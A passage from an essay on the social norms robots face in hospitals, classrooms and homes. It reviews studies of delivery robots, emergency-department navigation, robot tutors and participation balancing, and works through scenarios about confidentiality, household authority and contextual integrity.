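A table for the whole hospital can still be wrong for a particular ward. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) draws on observations and accounts of people's daily work in a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the medical units resisted the robot, which harmed their workflow. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers and babies after birth, made the same robot part of their routines and social life.

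Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients. Different patients gave the units different workflows, goals, social relations and uses of space. On the medical units, three things then counted against the robot:

- Staff had little tolerance for interruptions.
- Traffic and clutter in the corridors blocked the robot's path and caused breakdowns.
- The robot seemed to cost staff more than it gave them.

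Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a short summary of the research, shows how these problems arose. The robot kept to fixed hours, and on both units it needed someone to load linen into its tray. If nobody was there, the linen didn't move. Staff on the oncology unit were busy with emergencies and often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. On the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always available to load the robot.

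Staff also objected to the robot's manners. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that quotes press coverage of the study, reports that some people kicked the robot in frustration. One person complained that it "doesn't have the manners we teach our children", and found it insulting to stand aside for patients when the robot "just barrels right on". According to Mutlu, the robot's fixed behaviour happened to suit the relaxed post-natal ward, but the busier oncology staff found it demanding.

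The study can't show which of these causes mattered most, because the units differed in all of them at once. A more polite robot would still have needed someone to load it, and the oncology staff might have tolerated the robot's behavior if a loader had always been available. The study also covers only one hospital and a robot that is now old. Still, it shows that norms can differ between wards of the same hospital, and MultiCare's nurses made similar complaints about a newer robot that its makers had designed to be "socially intelligent". Researchers have started to collect norms for a nurse-assistant robot, and the differences between wards are a reason to ask about each one separately.

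The total time a delivery robot saves can also overstate its benefit to staff. If a robot makes six trips in a shift and saves a nurse five minutes each time, she gains half an hour, but she can't spend half an hour with a patient because the time comes in six pieces between other tasks. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) therefore recommends judging the benefit to staff by how the freed time fits their scheduled work, not just by the number of trips. It adds that one hospital's results apply to another only if the two have comparable workflows and resources. After observing nurses on inpatient units, Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that wider use depends on robots that fit clinical workflows.

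### Steering around the sickest patients

Interruptions are most dangerous in emergency departments. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report that staff there are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors that harm patients. When the rooms are full, staff treat some patients in the corridors, so a robot may have to pass a patient during treatment to reach a storeroom. According to UC San Diego's *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms*, clinicians thought robots would help most by delivering supplies. A robot doing this would have to recognise when staff are busy with a critically ill patient.

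*Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeDQN, a navigation system developed for this purpose. SafeDQN uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries routes in a simulated department, gains or loses points for each move, and learns which moves lead to the highest total. Some of the points depend on the acuity of the patients along the route, or how urgently they need care.

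The system estimates acuity from video of the people treating a patient. It relies on two observations about emergency care, that very ill patients usually have more staff around them and that those staff move faster. The estimate takes three steps:

1. An object detector finds the largest number of people visible at once, P.
2. A motion-tracking method estimates their average speed, v.
3. With T as the number of patients in treatment across the department, the system calculates

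acuity score = v × P / (1 + T).

Suppose the department has nine patients in treatment. Six people moving at a speed of 0.8 (in arbitrary units) around one patient give a score of 0.8 × 6 / 10 = 0.48. Two people moving at 0.2 around another give 0.04. If the department fills up to 19 patients, both scores halve although neither patient has improved. The patients' ranking stays the same, but with a fixed cut-off for "high acuity", the robot would recognise fewer urgent cases on the busiest nights. Taylor and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off in departments with many very ill patients, because otherwise the robot might find no route. This would also make the robot treat fewer cases as urgent.

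The map is a grid of squares, and the robot moves one square at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the destination and loses 0.04 points for an ordinary step, 0.15 for passing a low-acuity patient and 0.30 for passing a high-acuity patient. It loses 0.75 for entering the area of the patient rooms, whoever is inside. The penalty for passing a high-acuity patient is 0.26 points more than for an ordinary step, which equals the penalty for six and a half ordinary steps. So the robot should take up to six extra steps to avoid that patient, but only two to avoid a low-acuity patient (ignoring the discount that the method applies to later points). If the detour is longer, it should go straight past the patient. The penalties discourage the robot from passing urgent patients but don't forbid it, so a hospital that never wants a robot near a resuscitation would have to add a separate rule.

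The points also leave out the urgency of the robot's errand. A robot with a box of gloves and a robot with a drug for a patient in cardiac arrest both earn 1 point on arrival and lose the same number of points for passing other patients. The robot with the drug should probably take the direct route, for the same reason that a crash cart may be less polite than a mail robot.

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with random movement and with two standard methods for finding short routes, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, on four simulated maps, averaging the results over 100 runs. SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer high-acuity penalties than the other methods, but A* and Dijkstra's algorithm rarely incurred them either. On three of the maps, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm averaged 0.3 or fewer per run, and SafeDQN averaged 0.1 or fewer. The clearest gain came on the fourth map with one of the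 two motion-tracking methods, where SafeDQN averaged 0.3, A* 1.0 and Dijkstra's algorithm 1.5. SafeDQN passed more low-acuity patients there, as one would expect from the relative sizes of the penalties.

The paper also reports better path lengths for SafeDQN. Dijkstra's algorithm already finds the shortest route between two points, so the improvement probably reflects differences between the runs. In one condition, SafeDQN's routes averaged 17.2 steps, compared with 11.2 for A*.

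It is less clear whether the robot was avoiding the right patients. Taylor and colleagues knew of no collection of video from real emergency departments, so they made their own. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "gunshot wound trauma" and for the titles of hospital documentaries, and cut the scenes of patient treatment into 689 clips. They used software that counts people to label 139 clips as high-acuity. The tests therefore show that the robot can avoid crowded treatment areas, but not that these areas contain the sickest patients. A dangerously ill patient may have only one nurse at the bedside, and a large group may be students watching a demonstration. The researchers tested the system only in simulation, and they acknowledge that blocked views, noise and privacy concerns make cameras difficult to use in a real department.

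### Which nurse takes the next patient

SafeDQN helps a robot stay out of the way, and a robot could also help staff decide who comes first. On a labour ward, a "resource nurse" assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms, and changes the plan as labours progress. Giving every patient an equal share of nursing time would make little sense, because a nurse can generally look after two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room.

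In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained software to make such assignments. Ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients allow far too many combinations to calculate the best plan, and the researchers didn't know exactly what resource nurses try to achieve. Experts can usually say which facts they consider but find it harder to explain how they weigh them. So the researchers had seven resource nurses play a simulation of the ward for two and a half hours, which produced more than 3,000 decisions.

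The software compared each assignment a nurse made with the ones she could have made instead. From these pairs it learned to judge which of two assignments should come first. To give advice, it compares every possible assignment with each of the others and recommends the one that comes first most often. Software can learn norms about priority this way without anyone having to write them down.

Twenty-four other doctors and nurses then played the simulation four times each, twice with advice from Nao, the small humanoid robot, and twice with advice from a computer. In half of the rounds the advice was deliberately bad. The researchers chose the lowest-ranked assignment, either from all assignments or only from the possible ones. Some of this advice was absurd, such as sending a patient to an occupied room, and some was possible but poor, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who already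 had several.

Participants accepted 188 of the robot's 208 good recommendations (90.4%) and 26 of its 204 bad ones (12.7%). The computer's rates, 86.7% and 9.8%, were not significantly different from the robot's. The widely reported 90% applies only to the good advice. Participants accepted 52% of the robot's advice overall, because about half of it was deliberately bad. The difference between 90% and 13% is better evidence than the 90% alone, because people who simply obeyed the robot would have accepted good and bad advice equally often.

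Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that people accepting advice doesn't show that the advice was good. Nobody measured whether the accepted assignments were better for patients, and in a simulation no patient could come to harm. Absurd advice is also easier to reject than the plausible mistakes a real system would more often make, such as recommending a free nurse who lacks the experience for a difficult birth. Previous good advice may make mistakes harder to catch. Participants accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad advice when it followed rounds of good advice, compared with 6.7% when they had received only bad advice. For the robot, acceptance of bad advice did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

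The rate is also of little use in deciding when a robot may interrupt, because the robot and the computer in the simulation interrupted people who had no real patients to look after. Gombolay and colleagues then tried the robot on a real labour ward, where it read the staff's whiteboard with its camera. It gave advice only when someone pressed a button on a laptop and asked a question. Three people asked ten questions over three hours, and three of the questions failed because of background noise. Waiting to be asked is probably the right behaviour for a robot like this, but it also means that the robot says nothing when a busy nurse has overlooked a problem.

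A physician who tried the robot thought it could spread work more evenly among nurses. At some hospitals, the physician said, junior nurses got the next patient while senior nurses were allowed to have only one. Software that learns from decisions at such a hospital would learn to give senior nurses fewer patients. If it learned at a hospital with equal workloads and was then used at one of these hospitals, its advice might seem fairer to the junior nurses but break a norm that the senior nurses take for granted.

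### A cheerful answer to grave news

Some urgent or delicate situations involve little movement. When a doctor tells a family that someone has died, a few people sit quietly in a room, so SafeDQN would give the scene a very low acuity score. A robot that rolled in with clean linen at that moment would offend the people there.

A robot can also get the tone wrong. If a patient tells a companion robot that her cancer has spread, and it smiles, thanks her brightly for sharing and suggests a quiz, it has broken a norm, because people expect anyone who hears such news to respond seriously. This is true even if the robot has not physically harmed her, revealed anything private or treated her worse than other patients. A robot can make this mistake even when a language model has given it suitable words, if its face and voice stay cheerful by default. Moxi's eyes turn into hearts when it interacts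 with people, which might please a new mother but hurt someone who has just been at a deathbed.

A hospital can't choose one suitable tone for every robot. A child who is nervous about a blood test may want a cheerful robot, and a seriously ill patient may prefer jokes to sympathy. The right tone also depends on the robot's role. For *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), people helped design robots for the emergency department and two other kinds of care site, and they gave the robot a comforting or entertaining role at only one of the other two. A delivery robot doesn't need to console patients, so it could put on a neutral face and leave quietly. A companion robot has invited the patient to talk, so it can't just leave. It could stop smiling, acknowledge what she said in a few plain words and ask whether she would like it to call a nurse.

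To do this, the robot first has to notice that the news is grave. In the example, it can tell from her words without reading her face (though the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools has a medical exception). The robot's software also has to allow it to talk about such news. In the trials with ARI, patients were frustrated partly by limits on the topics the robot could discuss. A robot that can only talk about directions and the weather might give an irrelevant reply to a patient's bad news.

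## Classrooms: the robot's role and what it may report

Pupils have less say over a robot than most patients do. They are minors, a teacher decides what they do during the lesson, and their parents aren't there to object. This affects the answers to all five questions.

The teacher's orders come first. Pupils may ask the robot for help with the work the teacher has set, but they can't tell it to do the work for them or to ignore a classmate. Parents mostly use their authority in advance, by giving or refusing consent. A pupil who doesn't want to work with the robot should also be able to say so. In *The Robot Made Us Hear Each Other*, Neto, Correia and colleagues (2023) tested a robot in group discussions with children from nine schools. They got consent from the children's guardians and still let each child stop at any time.

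When a robot may interrupt a pupil depends on what the pupil is supposed to be doing. *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) describes a robot tutor that prompted children who hesitated while sorting numbers. After six seconds without a move, the robot had a 25% chance of suggesting a number to work on, and the same chance again every two seconds. A child who thought for just over 12 seconds would therefore have had a 68% chance of being interrupted (1 − 0.75⁴). Such suggestions may suit a child practising alone with the robot, but they would be unfair help in a test, and everyone would hear them in a silent classroom.

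The robot rarely has a reason to touch a pupil, and even moving closer can single a pupil out in front of the class. It should decide whom to help first based on the teacher's aim for the lesson, which also determines how it divides its time. The hardest of the five questions is what the robot may record or repeat, and the answer depends partly on the robot's role.

### Tutor, fellow pupil or assistant

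A robot tutor teaches or drills one pupil or a small group. A robot in the role of a fellow pupil learns alongside the children or lets them teach it. An assistant does jobs for the teacher, such as keeping a discussion going. A school could start from these permissions:

| May the robot... | Tutor | Fellow pupil | Teacher's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct a pupil? | Yes, on the exercise it teaches | By asking a question or suggesting another answer | Only against answers the teacher has supplied |
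| praise? | Yes, for specific work | Yes, as a classmate would, but without giving marks | Yes, for joining in |
| discipline? | No, but it may pause the exercise and call the teacher | No | It may repeat a rule the teacher has stated, but not punish |
| admit ignorance? | Yes, and pass the question to the teacher | Yes, as part of the role | Yes, and pass the question to the teacher |
| keep a confidence? | Harmless ones, without promising secrecy | The same, though pupils may expect more | The same, after reminding pupils that it works for the teacher |

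A robot's role in the classroom can change the purpose of its questions. Asano, Maidment and colleagues (2024), in *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning*, studied students who taught ratio problems to a robot called Emma. In one exchange, Emma accepts that the next step is to multiply and then asks the students how they know. A tutor who asked this would be testing them, but Emma is asking for help, and the students have to work out an explanation. The researchers wrote Emma's replies in advance, so the robot's ignorance is an act. Undergraduates will probably realise this, but a seven-year-old may not, so a school should tell young pupils that the robot is playing a part.

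A tutor that really doesn't know the answer has a stronger reason to admit it, because its pupils don't know the answer either and so can't easily catch its mistakes.

None of the three roles includes punishment. If a teacher punishes a pupil unfairly, the pupil's parents can ask the teacher to explain and can complain to the head. They can't do this with a robot, so decisions about discipline should stay with someone they can hold to account.

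### A friendlier tutor without better results

Designers often assume that friendlier robots behave more appropriately. Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme expected a friendlier tutor to teach better too. They tested this with 45 children aged seven or eight from one British primary school, who had not yet learned about prime numbers. The children sorted numbers on a touchscreen into "prime" and "not prime". The test numbers were between 10 and 70, so a child could classify each one by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

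The researchers divided the children into four groups of similar ability:

- Twelve children worked with a social version of the humanoid robot Nao. It looked at the child, used the child's name, waved when it said hello and varied its phrases. It also gave each child more practice on the divisions they had found hard.
- Eleven worked with an asocial Nao, which looked away, never used the child's name, repeated itself and waved in the middle of a sentence.
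- Eleven got the asocial robot's script from loudspeakers in the screen, with no robot present.
- Eleven only practised division, without lessons. They improved less at division than the screen group, which confirmed that the lessons worked.

The first three groups took a test of 12 numbers before and after the lesson. Guessing would give a score of about 6.

| Group | Before | After | Gain | p |
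|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asocial robot | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.2 | 0.027 |
| Screen only | 5.91 | 7.36 | 1.5 | 0.329 |
| Social robot | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.3 | 0.132 |

Only the children with the asocial robot improved significantly, but this is only weak evidence for the conclusion in Kennedy and colleagues' subtitle that a tutor's social behaviour can "negatively affect child learning". They tested each group against its own starting score and didn't report a test of one robot against the other. The two gains differ by about 0.85 points, and the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 1.2 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The researchers note that two or three unusual children could change which results are significant. The experiment also gives no support to the idea that the friendlier robot taught more.

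The robots differed in how they taught as well as in how friendly they were. The asocial robot reminded every child of every division rule, giving 44 reminders in all. The social robot gave a reminder only after a mistake, for a total of 22. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that the difference mattered, because children who got fewer reminders didn't do worse, but the design can't separate the effects of good manners from those of personalised teaching.

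The clearest differences were in how the children behaved. During the lesson on primes, they looked at the social robot for 26.9 seconds per minute and at the asocial one for 17.0, although the worked examples were on the screen. The researchers suggest that the social behaviour distracted them. The social behaviour also affected how the children saw the robot. The experimenters and the robot had told them several times that it was a teacher, but only 17% of those with the social robot said afterwards that it had been like one, compared with 64% of those with the asocial robot. Those with the social robot tended to call it a friend. Seeing the robot as a teacher had almost no correlation with learning (−0.11), so this can't explain the scores, but it shows that a school can't settle a robot's role just by telling children what it is.

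Other studies have found more benefit from friendly robots. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed a robot in a primary school as a learning companion for an extended period, and children learned more of a new subject when it personalised its behaviour. In his thesis, *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, Kennedy (2017) finds that more "immediacy", meaning behaviour such as gaze and gesture that makes a speaker seem close and attentive, generally tends to increase learning, but the cues also have to fit together. Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2017), in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning*, add that novelty and children's expectations may matter too. A session in the 2015 experiment lasted about 17 minutes, so the robot was new to the children throughout.

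A robot should therefore be friendly when it serves a purpose. For instance, a tutor can greet a child warmly, then look at the screen while explaining an example, to direct the child's attention there. A school may also want a polite robot regardless of the effect on test scores. Pupils still learned from the asocial Nao, even though it broke ordinary manners every time it looked away from a child who was looking at it. But if children pick up habits from robots, a school has a good reason not to use one that behaves that way.

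### Drawing out a quiet pupil

In group work, a robot can help by shifting attention from one pupil to another. Gillet, Cumbal and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Gaze Can Mediate Participation Imbalance in Groups with Different Skill Levels*, tested this with 72 people in a Swedish word game. A fluent speaker and a learner worked as a pair, giving the robot clues so that it could guess a word. With some pairs but not others, the robot adapted its gaze to encourage whoever had contributed less.

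The adaptive gaze led to more even participation, though the players' personal traits still had the most influence on how much they spoke. KTH's *Robots can use eye contact to draw out reluctant participants in group* (2021), the university's account of the study, is more enthusiastic than the published paper and quotes Gillet as saying that gaze can "help everyone to participate". Gaze has an advantage over calling on someone by name, which she also mentions, because a pupil can ignore a look without the whole group noticing.

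Children who can't see a robot's gaze can't respond to it, so Neto and colleagues designed a robot that also used sound. It was for groups of two sighted children and one with a visual impairment, aged 6 to 14. Dash, a small wheeled robot, rolled audibly towards the child who had spoken least, called the child's name and changed its lights to that child's colour. They compared two versions of the robot's behaviour with a discussion that had no robot. The directive version invited the quietest child to speak after every 15 seconds spent near someone. The organic version followed the conversation and invited the quietest child to speak about once a minute.

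The directive version balanced speaking time better across the 26 groups, but the children felt their classmates listened to them more with the organic version. Neither version changed the proportion of ideas the group accepted. The children also tended to obey the robot, which sometimes led to awkward silences and a sense of unfairness. A child who has nothing to add yet but hears their name every few seconds might reasonably feel picked on. Neto and colleagues also warn that children may engage less with each other when a robot mediates.

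Before balancing a discussion, the robot needs a measure of imbalance, and the choice of measure changes what it does. Let pᵢ be pupil i's share of the talk and n the number of pupils. Asano and colleagues compare several formulas, including

- an index of concentration, √[(Σpᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)], which is 0 when everyone talks equally and 1 when one person does all the talking;
- entropy, −Σpᵢ logₙ pᵢ, which is 1 when everyone talks equally and 0 when one person does all the talking.

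Suppose three pupils talk for 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.2% of the time. The concentration is 0.497 and the entropy 0.643. In another group, the shares are 77%, 11.5% and 11.5%. The concentration rises to 0.655, but the entropy is almost the same, at 0.636. A robot using concentration would step into the second group first, while one using entropy would treat the two groups as about equally unbalanced. The first group needs somebody to invite the nearly silent pupil to speak, while the second needs somebody to get the talkative pupil to pause.

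What the robot counts also matters. In their first study, of 13 pairs of undergraduates, Asano and colleagues found significant links between balance and learning only when they measured balance by words or speaking time. Counting turns gives an "okay" the same weight as a full explanation. The study was small and exploratory, and it can't show that balance caused the learning. Pairs who understood the problems may have found it easier to share the talking.

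To help pupils participate equally, a robot usually has to give some of them more attention than others. For example, a pupil who is still learning the language needs more chances to speak it than a fluent classmate does. According to the *Equity* entry in the HRI Value Compass, ethics experts consulted for the review *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) also preferred equity to equality. But the robot has to know why a pupil is quiet. If she is shy, an invitation to speak may help. If she is working something out, the invitation interrupts her, and if her grandfather died last week, the teacher may have decided to leave her alone. The teacher should be able to tell the robot to stop inviting a particular child without giving it the reason.

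Robots can also draw in pupils whom their classmates leave out. In *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*, Gillet, van den Bos and Leite (2020) worked with 39 children, 13 of whom had arrived in Sweden within the previous two years. The newcomers became more outgoing when the robot mediated. A friendly manner may suit this job better than it suits a lesson on prime numbers. *Designing for Robot-Mediated Interaction*, which describes ten weeks with a robot in a real classroom, recommends personalised, friend-like communication and a robot that speaks two languages.

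### What teachers worry about

For *The case of classroom robots* (2017), Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 77 practising and trainee teachers in Sweden, Portugal and the UK. Before the discussions, the participants watched a short video about robots and read a story about one called Gwen. In the story, Gwen notices from a 12-year-old girl's voice, face and posture that the girl is struggling with map scales, and gives her an extra tutorial.

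**Privacy.** Teachers already handle sensitive information about pupils, and some thought a robot would change little. Others objected to the level of detail, especially to a stored record of a child's emotions. They feared that a label from childhood could follow a pupil into adult life, or that hackers, companies or the police might get the data. Some doubted that consent would solve this, because parents with little education might sign forms they didn't understand. Yet most participants wanted teachers to have access to the data. Serholt and colleagues point out that the teachers contradicted themselves by wanting to protect pupils' privacy from outsiders but not from the school.

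**The robot's role and authority.** Participants worried about losing their jobs to robots. They preferred a robot that let pupils practise what a teacher had already introduced, and doubted that it could judge a story or a letter. They thought pupils might treat the robot as all-knowing and believe it over the teacher when the two disagreed. This is another reason for a robot to admit when it doesn't know something and send pupils back to the teacher.

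**Effects on children.** Some participants feared that children would become worse at reading faces, or would get used to giving orders to an obedient machine and then treat people the same way. Others thought a robot could help because pupils often hide what they don't understand for fear of judgement, and might admit it to a robot. One objection was that this could teach pupils to hide it from people even more.

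**Responsibility.** The teachers accepted responsibility for keeping pupils safe around a robot, but not for looking after the robot. One said that if something went wrong, "it is always going to be your fault". They were much less sure who would be responsible for emotional harm that became apparent only years later. One pointed out that a teacher can tell a colleague that calling pupils stupid is inappropriate, but can't have that conversation with a robot.

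These worries are not evidence of how robots affect children. The discussions took place in 2014, and the participants had little or no experience of classroom robots. The video included clips from the science-fiction films *I, Robot* and *Robot and Frank*, which may have shaped what people said. The researchers didn't set out to count how many teachers held each view. Pupils may see things differently. Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues (2016) report in *Students' Normative Perspectives on Classroom Robots* that students were generally positive about classroom robots, though they found some aspects more acceptable than others.

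### Robots that can talk about anything

The 2015 tutor chose from a few stock phrases, and Emma matched what students said to prewritten replies, so neither could say much outside its lesson. A robot that runs on a language model can respond to almost anything a pupil brings up, including a question the teacher would rather answer herself. It can also give a wrong answer fluently, so the risk that pupils will believe it too readily is probably greater than when the focus groups met.

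Research on such robots doesn't necessarily measure what a school needs to know. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026), people played a cooperative word game with a Nao robot that ran on a language model, while the researchers tracked where the players looked. The robot's gaze made no difference to how quickly players first looked at the words it proposed. Players looked at the robot more often when asking it to confirm something. The researchers think that the talking, in a demanding game, mattered more than the robot's gaze. If that also holds in a classroom, a glance may do less to draw out a pupil when the robot talks a lot. But this study measured where people looked, while Gillet and colleagues measured how much people spoke, so the two results don't contradict each other.

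The game wasn't a school trial, and where players look is weak evidence of what pupils learn. A trial in a school would need to record how often the robot's answers were wrong, how often it said it didn't know, and whether pupils could still do the work without it. It should also record what the robot stored and who read it. The wider literature is of limited help with these questions. Of the 43 publications from 2006 to 2023 that Abbo and colleagues selected on values in human-robot interaction, 24 were about healthcare and only five about education.

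### A pupil tells the robot a secret

A ten-year-old practising fractions with a robot tutor might ask, "Can you keep a secret?" Some robots are designed in ways that encourage this. Serholt and colleagues describe an earlier classroom robot that told children made-up personal details, such as that it liked their teacher, and shared more of them the longer a child spent with it. The children in the 2015 experiment who saw the tutor as a friend might have expected it to keep their secrets.

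When a child asks the robot to keep a secret, it has to answer before it knows what the secret is, so it can't safely say yes. It could say it won't repeat private things to classmates but will tell a grown-up at school if somebody might be in danger. If the school also wants it to report cheating, it has to say that too. This warning may stop some children from talking, which is a real drawback. But without it, if a child's secret revealed a danger, the robot would have to break its promise or stay silent.

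If the secret is that she has a crush on a boy in her class, the robot should keep it private, because neither her teacher nor her parents need to know. The robot also shouldn't store the remark, even though many designs save past conversations to make the robot seem more personal. If it asked her about the boy the following week while his friends were at the next table, it would accidentally reveal her secret.

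Suppose instead that she copied yesterday's homework. Now her classmates have an interest in fair marks, and the teacher has the authority to deal with cheating. But homework is also practice, and she may have copied it because she doesn't understand fractions. The robot could encourage her to tell the teacher, and report only that she needs more help with fractions, which a tutor would report anyway. If it reported every confession, pupils would soon stop admitting what they can't do, and the school would lose the benefit some of the teachers hoped for. Stealing the answers to tomorrow's exam is more serious, because if the robot stayed silent, the cheating would go ahead and harm the other pupils. A school could reasonably require the robot to report this, provided pupils know the rule beforehand.

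If she says that her uncle hits her when her mother is at work, her safety outweighs her wish for secrecy. The robot should take her seriously, tell her it will inform someone who can help, and immediately alert the staff member responsible for child protection. It should leave detailed questions to trained people, because clumsy ones could influence what she says later. It also shouldn't automatically notify her family. Parents normally have a strong claim to know what happens to their child at school, but here a message home could reach the person who is hurting her.

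Many signs of abuse are less clear. A child who says she doesn't want to go home may be afraid, or may only want to avoid a piano lesson. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a real sign of abuse, and that the robot's software flags 95% of these conversations and 2% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the ten real cases and raise about 200 false alarms. So a person has to assess each alert before anyone acts on it. The robot should pass on the child's words and what prompted them, without adding a guess about what happened at home.

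Even then, a staff member would read private remarks from about 200 conversations in which nothing was wrong. A school may accept this to find the real cases, but it should limit the damage. Only the child-protection staff should see the alerts, because the class teacher doesn't need to read them. The child-protection staff should delete false alarms in line with the school's rules on records, and no alerts should go in the file that the robot uses to choose the next exercise.

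## Homes: whose rule counts and what stays private

Hospitals have policies and schools have head teachers, but each household makes its own rules, mostly without stating them, and its members may not agree on them. A mother may let the robot into the study while the father wants it kept out, and a lodger may not have been consulted.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet… but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, had households try to settle such matters. In a laboratory furnished like a living room, they asked 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, to design a robot they would be willing to share. Participants tried out their ideas on Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen, while a researcher in the room controlled it. Most participants were white and well educated. Each household came once, for two hours at most, so the study shows what people ask for before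 living with a robot, which may differ from what they want after a year.

When a robot may interrupt depends partly on who else can hear it. In one of the study's scenarios, a woman asks the robot to remind her at 7 a.m. to order balloons for Emma's surprise party. If the robot says this aloud in the kitchen, Emma may hear it. Participants suggested that a robot should announce only that it has a reminder, or send the details to the person's phone. Several households thought it more respectful for the robot to speak before entering a room, but some participants disliked being interrupted.

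A robot's presence can bother people even when it does nothing, so how close it may come is also a matter of taste. One woman said it would feel strange to have it around when she wanted to watch a film alone. A 19-year-old didn't want it to wait in the living room, because his father was always there, and suggested the basement. The rule for touch is simpler, because a robot that helps someone wash or dress needs that person's agreement, even if someone else bought it.

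A home robot can usually serve relatives in turn, though one person's medicine should come before another's game. Deciding whose orders the robot should follow and what it may repeat is harder.

### Who has a say in a home

At least six kinds of people can have a claim to direct a household robot. These defaults seem reasonable where a family hasn't agreed on anything else:

| | May usually decide | May not decide alone |
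|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether to keep the robot, and its basic settings | What it reports about other adults |
| Parent | What a young child may ask it to do | Whether it secretly watches a teenager |
| Child | To send it away, or ask for help the parents allow | To remove the parents' safety settings |
| Person cared for | How it helps with their own body, room and routine | What hours the carer works |
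| Paid carer | How to use it for agreed care | To change the care plan or see family recordings |
| Guest | Whether it touches or records them | To give it chores or see household data |

One person can hold several of these roles, and two people can hold the same one. If a grandmother buys a robot for her grandson, she owns it, but his parents decide what he may do with it. If the parents disagree, the table doesn't resolve whose rule counts. A carer who has to leave at nine may want the robot to get a man out of bed at eight, although he wants to sleep until ten. It's his routine, so the robot shouldn't lift him against his will, but he may then have to wait for the next carer.

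In the study by Li and colleagues, one mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off. The mother could see the two of them "going back and forth", and wondered who should be able to switch the robot on and off.

Under a simple hierarchy, the robot would always follow the mother's wishes. That makes sense if she wants to know whether a toddler has climbed out of bed, but an 11-year-old can expect some privacy, and her mother can knock on the door herself. Of the eight households that brought children, six discussed parental controls. They wanted to restrict younger children's use of the robot and let older ones use it, with permission required for sensitive tasks. Parents also wanted to review older children's interactions with the robot. If they can, a teenager who confides in it should know that.

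The robot also has to know who is speaking. One mother said that her three-year-old talks all the time, and asked how the robot would recognise a command. Most participants wanted separate profiles, with the robot identifying people by voice, face or fingerprint. Separate profiles protect members of the household from one another, but the robot has to collect more personal data to tell them apart. A family could also write down its rules for the robot, as in the household test *LUDIUS*, but family members would first have to agree on them.

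### A daughter asks about her father's drinking

Suppose a woman buys a robot for her father, who is 79 and lives alone. It brings him meals and can call for help if he falls. She suspects he has started drinking again and asks the robot to tell her whenever he drinks, but he tells it not to.

She owns the robot, so she can change its basic settings or take it back. But paying for it gives her no authority over what he drinks. If she had hired a cleaner for him instead, the cleaner wouldn't have to tell her how many empty bottles there were. He is an adult in his own home, and the information is about him. As long as he can make his own decisions, the robot should do as he says.

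The robot should also refuse in the same words every day, for instance by saying that it doesn't report on what he drinks. If it answered "no" on the days when he was sober and "I can't tell you" on the others, she would soon work out what the second answer meant.

The daughter could reply that people with a drinking problem often deny it, so his refusal may be a symptom, and that she is the one who will find him if he falls down the stairs. This is a serious argument, but a robot could easily misread the signs. He may be swaying because of an ear infection or a new medication, and the brown liquid in his glass may be cold tea. If she doubts that he can decide for himself, a doctor can assess him. In many countries, a court or a document he signed earlier can then give her the authority to decide for him. The robot should respect that authority, but it shouldn't conclude on its own that he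 has lost the ability to choose.

If her goal is to keep him safe, the robot can often help without reporting his drinking. They could agree that it alerts her if he falls, misses two meals or hasn't got up by noon, whatever the reason. This may also work better, because a man who knows the robot reports his drinking can switch it off or drink in a room it doesn't enter, and then it can't call anyone when he falls.

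His instruction has limits too. If he falls after drinking, the robot should call an ambulance and tell the paramedics about the alcohol, because it may affect how they treat him. If he is about to drive his grandchildren to school after drinking, his claim to secrecy is much weaker because other people are in danger. The robot needs a way to weigh conflicting norms like these.

### Which information may pass to whom

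The robot may therefore tell a paramedic about his drinking while keeping it from his daughter. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can produce this result, but a rule that labelled his drinking "private" could not, because it would treat the paramedic and the daughter alike. Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

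On this theory, privacy doesn't mean that information stays hidden. It means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the social context, such as medicine, education or friendship. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
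- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "required by law".

A norm that leaves one of these out is ambiguous. For example, "The robot may share health information" omits the recipient and the condition for sharing. In the father's case, the subject, sender and type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the condition change.

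Suppose a robot is putting clothes away in a bedroom when a woman tells her sister on the phone that she has stopped taking her antidepressants. Her husband, her doctor and the robot's manufacturer all later ask for what it heard.

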